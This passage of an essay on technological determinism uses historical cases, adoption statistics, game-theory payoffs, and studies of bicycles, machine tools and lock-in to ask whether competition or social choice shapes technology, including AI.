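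Dafoe's best historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa shogunate, which ruled from 1603 to 1868, brought gunmaking under central control and let it dwindle, and Japan managed without modern weapons for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move upwind without sails, and demonstrated their cannon. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and its successors set out to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe exaggerates when he says the Japanese forgot how to make firearms, since farmers went on using thousands of guns to protect their crops. But the rest of the history supports him, because Japan's rulers had a choice only as long as the sea kept stronger states away.

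Japan also kept the policy for two centuries, or about eight generations, which suggests that competition left it some room to choose. Dafoe's theory accounts well for Japan's industrialisation, but does little to explain why it happened in the 1860s rather than the 1760s or the 1960s.

His other case, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is Britain's many small local power stations. They suited the country's tradition of local government, and it kept them until they became too expensive. Dafoe said in the interview that this lasted until the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament created the body that built the national grid, after the First World War had exposed how badly the local systems served industry. The correction helps his argument slightly, because a war still came before the change, but it also shows that a large country put up with an inefficient system for decades.

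Governments that copy in anticipation may also be responding to a rival that doesn't exist. Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about a German atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one. The United States continued its own project after defeating Germany, and dropped the bombs on Japan. Competition drove the Manhattan Project, but largely through a mistaken belief, and better intelligence might have delayed the bomb. Anyone who shapes what a government believes about its rivals therefore has some influence over what it builds.

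### Two centuries of technology adoption

The theory implies that countries take up new technologies faster when they have more to fear from each other. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested this on twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity. Their data cover about 160 countries between 1820 and 2008, with more than 80,000 observations in the main analysis. For each country and year, they measured the growth in each technology's use per head. They stopped counting a technology once it became obsolete, so that a fall in telegrams after the telephone arrived would not count as falling behind.

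They measured competition by how evenly power was spread among states. Each state's share of world power, π, is an average of its shares of population, urban population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel output, and energy use. With n states, concentration is

C = √[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

C measures how concentrated power is among states, from 0 if all are equally powerful to 1 if a single state has everything. Milner and Solstad expected countries to adopt new technologies faster when C is low. In their model, a government weighs established firms that want to block a new technology against consumers who want it, and all of them would suffer if the country lost a dispute with another state. When such disputes become more likely, the government has more reason to overrule the firms.

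The data fit the model. A one-standard-deviation fall in C, from 0.28 to 0.24, is associated with a rise in the average adoption rate from 4.26% to 5.6% a year, which shortens the time a technology's use takes to double from about 16 years to about 12. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When Milner and Solstad excluded televisions and cash machines, which are little use against a foreign threat, the relationship became about 20% stronger.

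Sweden's railways illustrate how military competition can overcome resistance to a technology. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament refused to fund railways, and some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera. Private schemes also failed. After the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, parliament soon agreed to public funding, and a future finance minister compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15% of its revenue on them.

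A relationship like this can't prove that competition was the cause, because so much else changed over the same two centuries. Milner and Solstad's measure of power also includes steel and energy, which depend on technology, although the result held when they left both out. Their main model accounts for only about 9% of the variation in adoption across countries, technologies and years, so factors outside the model mostly determine whether a given country takes up tractors.

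The study is still the best quantitative evidence for Dafoe's mechanism, and it counts against the idea that a technology spreads at its own natural speed. Competition between states seems to affect how quickly people get to use an existing technology. But when Milner and Solstad checked whether a more competitive world also invented these twenty technologies sooner, they found no link.

### Why two rivals build what neither wants

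Competition can make people develop a technology even when all of them would prefer that nobody did. Suppose countries A and B can each develop a powerful new system or hold back. The numbers below give the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B holds back | B develops |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A develops | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back too and 8 by developing alone. If B develops, A gets nothing by holding back and 3 by developing. A is better off developing in both cases, and so is B, so both develop and get 3 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

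Neither country is making a mistake, so explaining the situation to them won't help. A promise won't help either, since each would gain by breaking it. But the result depends on what each country stands to gain or lose from its choices, which people can change.

One way is to inspect and punish. Suppose that an outside body detects a country's secret programme with probability q and imposes a penalty worth F. Developing while the other side holds back is then worth 8 − qF on average, and an agreement is stable if this is less than 6, so that

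qF > 2

With a penalty of 5, inspectors need to catch more than 40% of secret programmes to keep an agreement going. Catching just over 40% is not enough to start one between countries that distrust each other. If A expects B to cheat, A compares 3 − qF with zero and will still develop unless qF is more than 3, which requires inspectors to catch over 60%. Between 40% and 60%, each country will do what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

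Inspection can work even without a penalty if the other side can respond in time. Suppose A cheats and B finds out after a fraction h of the agreement's planned length, then develops the system too. A gets 8 until then and 3 afterwards, an average of 3 + 5h, which is less than the 6 it would get by complying if h is below 0.6. On a ten-year agreement, B has six years to discover the cheating. This is reassuring for technologies that take a long time to pay off, but much less so for one whose first owner can use it to stop anyone else from catching up, because B's discovery would then always come too late.

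In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed atomic energy over to an international authority with inspectors and penalties. The Americans would give up their bombs once the controls worked, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Negotiations stalled because each side wanted the other to hold back first, and the plan failed. Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi studied it in 2021 for lessons about controlling powerful technologies.

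Agreements to restrict a technology are also harder to maintain when more parties are involved. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping its word, an agreement between two of them holds about 90% of the time, but one between ten holds only about 60% of the time. Milner and Solstad suggest that states can restrict a technology more easily when power is concentrated, as when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Since most AI computing power is in one country and much of the rest is in another, AI may be easier to control by treaty than a technology that dozens of states could build, but only while the hardware stays this concentrated.

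The payoffs also depend on how dangerous each country believes the system is. Suppose each country that develops it has a 15% chance of causing a disaster that lowers both countries' payoffs by 20. Developing alone is now worth 8 − 3 = 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so neither country wants to develop the system first. But if B develops it anyway, A gets −3 by holding back. If A develops it too, the chance of at least one disaster rises to about 28%, but A gets about −2.6, which is slightly better. So even two countries that fear a disaster will develop the system if each thinks the other is doing so. Convincing both of the danger makes an agreement possible, but each still needs a way to check that the other has stopped.

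### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety policy shows the same pressure on a firm. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Competition from an ordinary commercial rival could therefore be enough reason to continue.

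The old policy was a promise to hold back whatever the other side did, which in the example yields 0 if the other side develops. The new one makes the promise depend on having time to spare. A firm six months ahead can stop for six months and still be level with its nearest rival, but a firm with no lead falls behind at once. In November 2026, Anthropic's lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index lasted only days, so by that measure it had no time to spare.

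This is good evidence that competition weakened Anthropic's pledge, but weaker evidence that the company had no alternative, since it could have kept the pledge and accepted the loss of business. Even without rivals, a firm might have dropped a costly commitment to increase its profits or for some other reason. Competition also did not rule out every pause, because both Anthropic and OpenAI suspended some of their training later that year. Still, a company founded by people worried about AI safety decided that it could not promise to stop alone, which is roughly what the table predicts for anyone in its position.

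### Six technologies that people tried to refuse

Barnett and colleagues claim that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages and has no good substitute. They think people can delay or regulate such a technology but can't forgo it. This claim is more useful than their general claim that the future is fixed, because it predicts which refusals will last.

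Drago points out that this claim is also narrower. Earlier, the essay claims that technologies appear almost spontaneously once they become possible. Here it claims only that technologies with a decisive advantage are certain to appear, so many others presumably might or might not.

The six cases below differ widely in what people gave up and in who made them give it up.

| Technology | Advantage forgone | Who restrained it | For how long |
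|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Steady low-carbon electricity | Voters in Austria and Italy; regulators and investors in the US | In Austria since 1978; in the US, no new construction for over 30 years |
| Nuclear weapons | Unmatched destructive power | Individual governments; the 1968 non-proliferation treaty | 58 years so far for most countries, but never for the great powers |
| Human cloning | Genetic copies of chosen people | Legislatures and scientific bodies | 30 years since the first cloned sheep |
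| Strong encryption | Private messages and safe online trade | The US government | Until 2000 for most exports |
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing | The US from 1969; most states under the 1972 convention | 57 years in the US; the Soviet Union cheated |
| Supersonic airliners | Atlantic crossings in half the time | The US Congress and aviation regulator; airlines | No passenger service since 2003 |

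Nuclear power is the easiest case for Barnett and colleagues to explain. They say people could refuse it because coal, oil, gas and hydropower do much the same job. Austria went furthest in refusing it. Voters there rejected a finished reactor at Zwentendorf by about one percentage point in 1978, and the plant has never run. In the United States, rising costs were already putting investors off before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so public opposition explains only part of the decline. France, by contrast, went on to get about 70% of its electricity from reactors. The refusals determined who used nuclear power and how much, but did not affect whether the technology existed.

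Barnett and colleagues think nuclear weapons are the real test of whether countries can refuse a technology their rivals might build. Nothing else is nearly as destructive, and several countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. But the bomb spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 states might have it by the 1970s. In 2026 only nine did. Sweden worked towards a bomb and stopped, South Africa built six and dismantled them, and Japan and Germany could have built them long ago but have not.

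A determinist can point out that Japan and Germany are protected by American nuclear weapons, so they had a substitute for building their own. South Africa had no such substitute, yet its government gave up its bombs when it expected less danger from its neighbours and was about to lose power at home. The history of nuclear weapons therefore supports the determinist's prediction that the capability will arrive, but fewer countries have acquired it than the determinist predicts.

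Barnett and colleagues admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample". Scottish scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 and Chinese scientists cloned monkeys about twenty years later, yet there is no confirmed human clone. They reply that cloning would take many decades to bring a competitive advantage, because the clones have to grow up, and that only one generation has passed. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that cloning can't support either side yet, since almost nobody has had a strong reason to break the rules.

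Encryption fits Barnett and colleagues' account well, though they get some of the history wrong. US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, and in 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a way into encrypted calls. The chip failed within about three years. Barnett and colleagues say that the government prosecuted developers, but it investigated the best-known one, Philip Zimmermann, for three years and never charged him. They also say that these efforts collapsed within five years, which is true of the chip, but export controls had begun decades earlier and lasted until 2000.

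Secrecy had delayed a technology before that. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out a method of public-key encryption in 1973, and the agency hid it until 1997. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method in 1977, so GCHQ's silence delayed public use of the idea by about four years. We can rarely measure how long independent rivals take to repeat a secret discovery, but here we can.

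In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, although American trials had suggested that they could work over large areas. He could take that risk because the United States had nuclear weapons. The 1972 convention then banned biological weapons for every state that joined, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, which Russia admitted to in 1992. Because q in the earlier formula was close to zero, one would expect a suspicious state to cheat. The formula doesn't explain why so many other states apparently kept their word. They may not have given up much, since many generals thought the weapons slow, unreliable and dangerous to their own troops.

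Supersonic airliners offered a small advantage. From 1976 until 2003, Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. Congress stopped funding an American rival in 1971, and in 1973 the regulator banned supersonic passenger flights over land because of the noise. The president did not order an end to the ban until 2025. Concorde also used far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and most travellers preferred a cheap seat to a fast one. Regulation shrank Concorde's market, but that market would probably have been small anyway.

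### How well the prediction does

On the whole, the cases fit the pattern that Barnett and colleagues expect. Refusals have lasted where the technology had substitutes, as with nuclear power and supersonic flight, or where its advantages were slow to arrive, as with cloning. The attempt to restrict encryption failed. But four of these six cases were easy to refuse. Only nuclear weapons and encryption clearly offered large, quick advantages that no substitute could provide, and most countries refused nuclear weapons. Two hard cases with mixed results are too few to establish a general rule.

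Barnett and colleagues also mention Catholic monarchies that failed to control printing and so failed to stop Protestantism, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery. The printing example is weaker than they suggest, because Protestantism made very little progress in Spain or Italy, where the authorities censored books and persecuted heretics. The machinery example is better. Samuel Slater memorised the design of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machine, gave a false description of himself to emigrate, and had the machine working in Rhode Island by 1790. Even so, American manufacturers had to wait 21 years after Arkwright patented it in 1769.

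In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas defines restraint as a decision to withhold a technology's development, or at least its deployment, indefinitely. He argues that people delayed or abandoned a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many contemporaries thought inevitable. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he warns that many need much more investigation. Some will probably turn out to be technologies that did not work well enough, rather than cases of restraint. Early electric cars, for instance, lost to petrol cars partly because their batteries were poor.

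Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, has collected examples of technologies that people had strong incentives to pursue but did not. In "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022), she notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year. The ban followed a trial in which some vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever. There is still no licensed vaccine, so the science was difficult as well, but the potential benefit was large.

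This case suggests that the prediction leaves out who gains from a technology. A vaccine that saves half a million lives benefits humanity enormously, but most of those lives are in poor countries, and no government or firm would have gained a decisive lead over its rivals by developing it. Competition rewards advantages that the developer can keep. The world may therefore refuse very valuable technologies quite easily but struggle to refuse harmful ones that help whoever gets them first. Advanced AI appears to offer its developers considerable private advantage, in revenue and military use, which makes it harder to refuse than most of the technologies on Grace's list.

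Drago objects instead that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy once cost far more than coal. Governments and investors paid for it for decades before it could compete, and it became cheaper as engineers gained experience. Drago exaggerates when he says that it now provides close to half of all electricity (the share in 2024 was about a third), but his argument doesn't depend on the higher figure. If subsidies can produce a good substitute, whether a technology is irreplaceable depends partly on earlier political choices, and a determinist can't treat its irreplaceability as a fact of nature.

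His other example, the Apollo programme, supports his argument less well. It put people on the Moon long before any market would have paid for it, so economic incentives alone don't determine the order in which technologies are developed. But the United States went there to beat the Soviet Union, which is the sort of rivalry Dafoe describes. The flights stopped once the race was over, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

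Dafoe is cautious about choosing between paths in this way. He told 80,000 Hours that someone who wants to speed up one technology relative to another has to identify two workable options that others are neglecting, then predict the consequences of each. Identifying them is difficult because anyone who can spot the next workable technology could make a fortune from it, and predicting their consequences is even harder. He still thinks the idea is important. People could have invented the seatbelt before the car, and an invention like that would not have made any country lose a war.

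### When a delay counts as control

Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of holding a position that nothing could disprove, because they can explain any refusal of a technology by saying either that its advantages weren't decisive or that the refusal is only a delay. He has a good point, since they give both replies about cloning. They say that its advantage is slow to arrive and that one generation is too short to judge.

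The first reply becomes testable if someone estimates the advantage before the outcome is known. Military planners, investors and insurers routinely write such estimates, and a historian could collect them for Maas's 160 cases and compare them with what happened. Anyone can also make estimates now for technologies that people are still arguing about. If Barnett and colleagues named five technologies today whose advantages they considered decisive, later events could count against their claim in a way that they can't now.

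The second reply has the same fault as Engels's "last instance", and needs a date. "People will clone a human being within 40 years of Dolly", for example, will be true or false in 2036. A less crude way to weigh the evidence is to suppose that a ban has the same chance, f, of failing in any year. The probability that it survives for t years is then

(1 − f)^t

If bans on human cloning had a 10% chance of failing each year, they would have had only about a 4% chance of lasting the 30 years since Dolly. With a 2% chance of failing each year, they would have had about a 55% chance. The record is therefore strong evidence against the idea that such bans fail within a decade, but almost no evidence that they will last for centuries. The bans may also have been tested for less than 30 years, since nobody knows exactly when cloning a person became technically possible.

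Whether a delay amounts to real control depends on what people wanted the time for, not on a fixed number of years. A government that wants to train inspectors or pass a law needs a few years, and one that hopes to make an enemy less hostile may need decades. For the people alive at the time, a delay longer than their lives is the same as a permanent refusal. Judged by their purpose, the four years GCHQ gained from its secret were worth little, while Japan's rulers got most of what they wanted from two centuries of isolation.

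Some delays turn into permanent refusals. A technology is "only delayed" if somebody still wants it once the barrier is gone, and a substitute may have arrived by then. Airships, for example, lost their passengers to aeroplanes, and the owner of Zwentendorf eventually installed solar panels beside the unused reactor.

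## How institutions and interests set the direction of a technology

A country that has to automate its factories to keep up with its rivals may still have several ways to do it. When two machines do a job about equally well, competition doesn't determine which one people build, so something else must. Defenders of the social shaping of technology have mostly studied cases like this, which concern the direction of a technology more than its arrival.

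### How the bicycle got its shape

*The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) applies to technology a rule from the sociology of science that true and false beliefs must be explained in the same way. Physicists have believed in both X-rays, which exist, and N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903 and which don't exist. Under this rule, a sociologist can't explain the belief in X-rays just by saying that they are real. For Pinch and Bijker, a historian likewise can't explain a bicycle's success by saying that it worked, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

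Pinch and Bijker's example begins with the penny-farthing bicycle of the 1870s. A relevant social group is a set of people who see the same meaning in a machine. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists four such groups for this bicycle: its producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling. The athletes saw a fast machine that showed off their nerve, while many others saw one that threw its rider over the handlebars. They call this difference in meaning interpretive flexibility. It affects design because makers who listen to athletes will try to solve different problems from makers who listen to nervous riders. Closure comes when the groups stop disagreeing and one design becomes "the bicycle". By about 1898, that design was the low-wheeled model with a diamond frame and air tyres.

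Closure doesn't require anyone to solve the original problem. According to *The Social Construction*, John Boyd Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration, but few people liked it, and vibration didn't bother sporting cyclists. Sporting cyclists accepted the tyre once they found that it made them faster.

A determinist can explain much of this with arithmetic. The distance a bicycle travels for each turn of the pedals is

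distance = π × D × g

where D is the diameter of the driven wheel and g is the gear ratio. A penny-farthing's pedals turn the front wheel directly, so g is 1, and a 60-inch wheel takes the rider about 188 inches. With a chain and a gear ratio of 2, a 30-inch wheel does the same. Once makers had good chains, from about 1880, nobody needed a high wheel for speed, and after the air tyre the low bicycle was faster as well as safer. The social groups explain why designers worked on low bicycles before these were any quicker. They explain the final result less well, because racers would probably have switched within a few years even if no woman had ever cycled.

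The recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals lying back, is a better example of social shaping. In 1933 Francis Faure broke the world hour record on one, and the following year cycling's governing body banned recumbents from its races. The ban only partly explains why recumbents are rare, because they are also awkward in traffic and on hills. But it took racers, who would have paid the most for improvements, out of the market.

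### Two ways to automate a lathe

Early automatic machine tools depended heavily on one customer, the US Air Force. In *Social choice in machine design* (1979), the historian David Noble studied how the Air Force and the managers of large firms influenced the design of these tools.

Machine tools, such as lathes, cut metal into parts. By the 1940s engineers knew how to make one follow instructions on a tape, and the hard part was getting the instructions onto the tape. General Electric and a smaller firm, Gisholt, developed record-playback in 1946–47. The machine recorded a machinist's movements as he made the first part by hand, then repeated them. With numerical control, programmers turned a blueprint into a mathematical path for the cutting tool and coded it as numbers, so the instructions no longer came from the machinist's skill. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades, sold this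 idea to the Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952.

Noble thinks numerical control won partly because the Air Force spent at least $62 million on it over ten years. At first only one machine-tool builder invested its own money. In 1955 the Air Force began requiring numerical control in the tools it ordered for its stockpile, and it paid for more than 100 machines in its contractors' factories. It also promoted a single programming language, APT, which could direct a cut along five axes but needed large computers and mathematically trained staff. Noble says this held back simpler languages, which small firms could have used, for a decade.

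Noble's other explanation is that managers wanted control. Machinists who ran their own machines could also slow them down, and in 1946 they led the biggest strike in General Electric's history. Record-playback left machinists in charge, and potential customers at its demonstrations showed little interest. One asked for a machine that would do "what we say, not what we do". Noble asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators didn't write the programs. They claimed the work was too hard, gave up each objection as he answered it, and finally admitted they didn't want the operators to write them.

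Noble concedes that record-playback couldn't make the complicated four- and five-axis parts the Air Force needed, such as those for fighter wings. For simpler parts, he says, it was as accurate as numerical control and needed no programmers. He cites a 1968 British survey, which found that machinists kept their pay and their control of the work only where the machines had record-playback or similar controls. But the survey found only six record-playback machines, which is weak evidence that the method could have survived in the market.

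*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in *Technology and Culture*, reports that the historian David Brody called Noble's approach dogmatic and that Merritt Roe Smith thought Noble had disregarded economic explanations. The economic question is hard to settle because, according to Noble, firms rarely check whether a machine has paid for itself, so neither he nor his critics had good figures.

In December 1984 The New York Review of Books published a letter from B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company, who said that small workshops had adopted numerical control and put experienced machinists in charge of it. He estimated that such shops had about 90% of the machines. The journalist James Fallows replied with a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment and 60% of all machine tools. The survey disproves Kuttner's figure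 but also counts against Noble's argument, because a tool in a small plant was about as likely to be numerically controlled as one in a large plant. The advantage that the Air Force gave its big contractors had mostly disappeared within 30 years.

Cheap microprocessors helped by letting machinists type programs in at the machine. Japanese builders concentrated on simple, inexpensive models for small workshops, and from 1982 Japan made more machine tools than any other country. So different customers did produce different forms of the same technology, though the Air Force's version didn't stay dominant for long. Record-playback also survived. From 1969 the Norwegian firm Trallfa sold robots that learned to spray paint by recording a painter's movements.

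*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* supports an economic explanation for the later spread of computerised tools. Industries more exposed to these tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their output per worker and cut production jobs, so managers gained more than control over workers. But union members avoided the job losses, which suggests that institutions still influenced which workers were harmed.

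### People with no say in the design

In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that constructivists study the groups who take part in a design and neglect people who have no say in it, including those whom the finished machine will harm. For example, a historian using this method might leave machinists out of an account of numerical control because they had almost no part in designing it. *The Social Construction of Technology* tries to repair the method by adding ideas about structure and power from organisational sociology and political economy.

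Winner's "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) gives the example of a machine, developed by researchers at the University of California, that harvests tomatoes in a single pass. It cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs had disappeared by the end of the 1970s. Winner didn't think that anyone had plotted this. One could explain every feature of the harvester by studying the researchers, large growers and canners, without mentioning the people who used to pick the tomatoes.

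He is right about the harm, but people with no say in a design can still influence it if the designers want to avoid depending on them. The strike at General Electric was one reason managers wanted a machine that didn't depend on machinists. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2025) generalises the point in *Vectors for Workers*, claiming that employers introduce automation where workers cost most and resist most. Kautsky had said something similar about trade unions and wages.

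The writers and illustrators whose work was used to train AI were in much the same position as the tomato pickers. Developers didn't consult them, and many learned only afterwards that their work had been used. Some then sued, which is one way to make developers consider them.

### Systems that gather momentum

Thomas Hughes, the historian of electric power, argued in "Technological Momentum" (1994) that social shaping and determinism describe different stages in a technology's life. In his view, society shapes a young technical system more than the system shapes society, and the balance reverses as the system grows. He used "system" to mean the machines together with the firms, engineers, laws and customers around them. Technological momentum is the system's growing resistance to change, which comes from the capital and skill committed to it.

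Hughes's best example is the German chemical company BASF. Before the First World War it learned to make ammonia by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at very high pressure, and during the war it greatly expanded production for explosives. After 1918 it had chemists and equipment suited to high-pressure hydrogen chemistry, but too little work for them. The company used them to make methanol, and then to turn coal into petrol. Synthetic petrol cost far more than ordinary petrol, especially once oil prices fell in the Depression. In December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which Hitler's government guaranteed a price for its synthetic petrol. Each step made sense to managers who already had the staff and the plant, though nobody had planned this in 1913.

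A large enough shock can overcome momentum, so it isn't strict determinism. Hughes cited the 1973 oil crisis, which pushed American carmakers towards smaller cars. However, historians usually detect momentum by watching a system resist change, so it is circular to then say that momentum caused the resistance. To make a forecast, they would need to measure momentum beforehand, for example by the value of equipment that has no other use.

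Investment in data centres gives the AI industry much more momentum towards large-scale computing than towards any particular design of AI. A data centre's buildings and power lines last for decades, but its chips go out of date within several years and can train many kinds of model in the meantime.

### How an early lead can become permanent

Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because makers gain experience, suppliers appear and users can share their work. In "Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events" (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that when such technologies compete, small early accidents can decide which one wins.

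Suppose that technologies A and B are competing and buyers arrive one at a time. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each earlier adoption adds 3 points to the value of A or 2 points to the value of B. If a people have already bought A and b have bought B, the next buyer compares these values:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 3a | 5 + 2b |
| Prefers B | 5 + 3a | 10 + 2b |

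If the first three buyers all prefer B, then b is 3 and a is zero. A fourth buyer who prefers A gets 10 from A but 11 from B, so buys B. Everyone after that also buys B, because its lead keeps growing. After 20 sales, B is worth 45 to people who prefer A and 50 to people who prefer B. If all 20 had bought A, it would have been worth 70 to the first group and 65 to the second, so both kinds of buyer have ended up with the worse technology. The chance that the first three buyers all prefer B is one in eight, and nobody who knew only the two technologies could have predicted the result.

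No single buyer can correct this, because the first to switch would get at most 10. The buyers could correct it by switching together, and a government or a rich company could do so by subsidising the early users of A. This numerical example illustrates Hughes's claim, because the outcome is easier to change before the first few sales than afterwards.

Nuclear power may be a real case of lock-in. The economist Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that most reactors use ordinary water partly because the US Navy had chosen that design for submarines, which gave it a head start over possibly better ones. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that such cases were common. In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), they found that the evidence for the best-known example, the supposed inferiority of the standard typewriter keyboard, was poor and came partly from the inventor of a rival keyboard.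 They also argued, plausibly, that if a losing technology were much better, someone could make money by paying people to switch. Lock-in therefore probably lasts only where the benefit of changing is smaller than the cost of organising it.

### Which chips, which ideas

The computer scientist Sara Hooker applied similar reasoning to AI in "The Hardware Lottery" (2020). She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than its rivals. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a neural network to read handwritten digits using most of the basic techniques that AlexNet used in 2012. For most of the 23 years in between, most researchers preferred other methods. Ordinary processors were slow at the huge numbers of simple multiplications that neural networks need, and researchers had not yet started using gaming graphics cards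 for this work.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and most large language models have used since, also suits these chips. Earlier recurrent networks process a text word by word, so 1,000 words take 1,000 steps in a row. A transformer compares every word with every other, which takes a million comparisons for the same text, but the chip can do them at the same time. On a processor that did one thing at a time, the transformer would have looked wasteful. Chip makers then added circuits for the kind of arithmetic that successful models use most. This made rival ideas relatively slower, so Arthur's process applies to researchers here as it does to buyers.

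Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019). He argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually win, whatever researchers prefer. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, experts spent years building human knowledge into their programs, and programs based on larger-scale search or learning then beat theirs. If institutions decided which ideas won, these experts should have kept their lead, because they had the prestige and the university posts.

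Sutton's examples are good evidence that one family of methods beats another, but they don't show which method will win within a family. Hooker's argument applies to that second question. Recurrent networks are a general learning method too, but they had to be refitted to the graphics chip before they could compete again. When Albert Gu and Tri Dao revived the idea in 2023 with a model called Mamba, they planned its calculations around the way the chip moves data in and out of memory. The idea came back within a few years, so losing Hooker's lottery may often mean only a delay.

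Sutton's lesson also depends on computing becoming much cheaper, and people who accept it can still disagree about what to build. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that large language models were the right path, because they imitate human text and don't learn from their own experience. Most of the industry was building them at the time, and often cited his essay as a justification.

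### Assistants or autonomous agents

The most important current dispute about AI's direction is whether it will mainly help people do their jobs or do the jobs itself. Barnett and colleagues call this a false choice. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to use it, they argue, so the number of clean rooms depends on the number of cleaners, whereas a thousand humanoid robots could clean a thousand rooms without anyone there. They accept that AI will assist workers for now because its abilities are limited, but they expect it to fully automate nearly every job eventually.

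The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that people choose between these directions and have often chosen badly. They favour machines that give workers better information and new tasks. One example is the computer mouse, which Douglas Engelbart developed in the 1960s as part of a programme to extend human abilities. They also think policy encourages replacing workers. Acemoglu and two other economists estimated in 2020 that US taxes added more than 25% to the cost of labour but only about 5% to the cost of equipment and software.

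Suppose a job costs $100 in wages or $110 in machinery. After those taxes the worker costs $125 and the machine $115.50, so the firm automates even though the machine uses more resources. The taxes lead the firm to automate once the machinery costs less than about $119 before tax, instead of $100. If machinery gets 2% cheaper each year, this brings automation forward by more than eight years. If it gets 20% cheaper each year, the difference is about nine months. Barnett and colleagues could therefore accept everything Acemoglu and Johnson say about taxes and still expect full automation soon, provided that the cost of AI keeps falling quickly.

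In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject determinism about AI and expect people to keep control of it. They think that businesses will adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that more and more work will consist of directing and checking it. Whether an employer keeps the checker depends on a simple comparison. If the AI makes a mistake with probability p, each mistake does harm worth L and checking costs c, it pays to drop the checker when

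p × L < c

If the error rate is 2% and each check costs $5, the firm should drop the checker when a mistake costs $100, because the expected harm is only $2. If a mistake costs $10,000, the expected harm is $200 and the firm should keep the checker. But if the law lets the firm leave its customers to bear the harm, the firm saves money by dropping the checker in both cases. Courts and legislatures therefore help decide how autonomous AI becomes.

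By the same formula, if the error rate fell to 0.02%, even the $10,000 mistake would justify only $2 of checking. Barnett and colleagues' conclusion follows if AI becomes reliable enough and employers are free to act on it. Neither condition is certain, and Hong's results suggest that AI isn't reliable enough yet. Airliners have been able to land themselves in passenger service since 1965, but regulators still require two pilots on the large ones, even though airlines would save money with fewer. Even if this is only a delay, as Barnett and colleagues could argue, it has lasted about sixty years, which is longer than a pilot's career.

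The usual measures of progress may push developers towards autonomy as well. METR's time horizon measures what a model can do alone, not how much faster a person works with its help, so a laboratory that wants a good score has a reason to build agents. In Pinch and Bijker's terms, the people who design the tests are a relevant social group, and they partly decide what "capable" means.

Someone can also accept that full automation is inevitable but deny that its results are. On this view, which is close to Kautsky's, people's material needs drive production towards better machines and rival designs eventually converge, but political choices determine who owns the machines, how employers use them and who benefits. If workers have little power over these choices, the reason is inequality rather than the technology.

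A machine and its ownership may not be so easy to separate, because owners can influence the machine's design, as the managers Noble studied tried to do. If a society waited for a technology to be developed before sharing it, the technology might already be designed to do without workers. But the Soviet Union's American-style steelworks suggest that a change of owner doesn't guarantee a different machine.

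### Who gains from calling it inevitable

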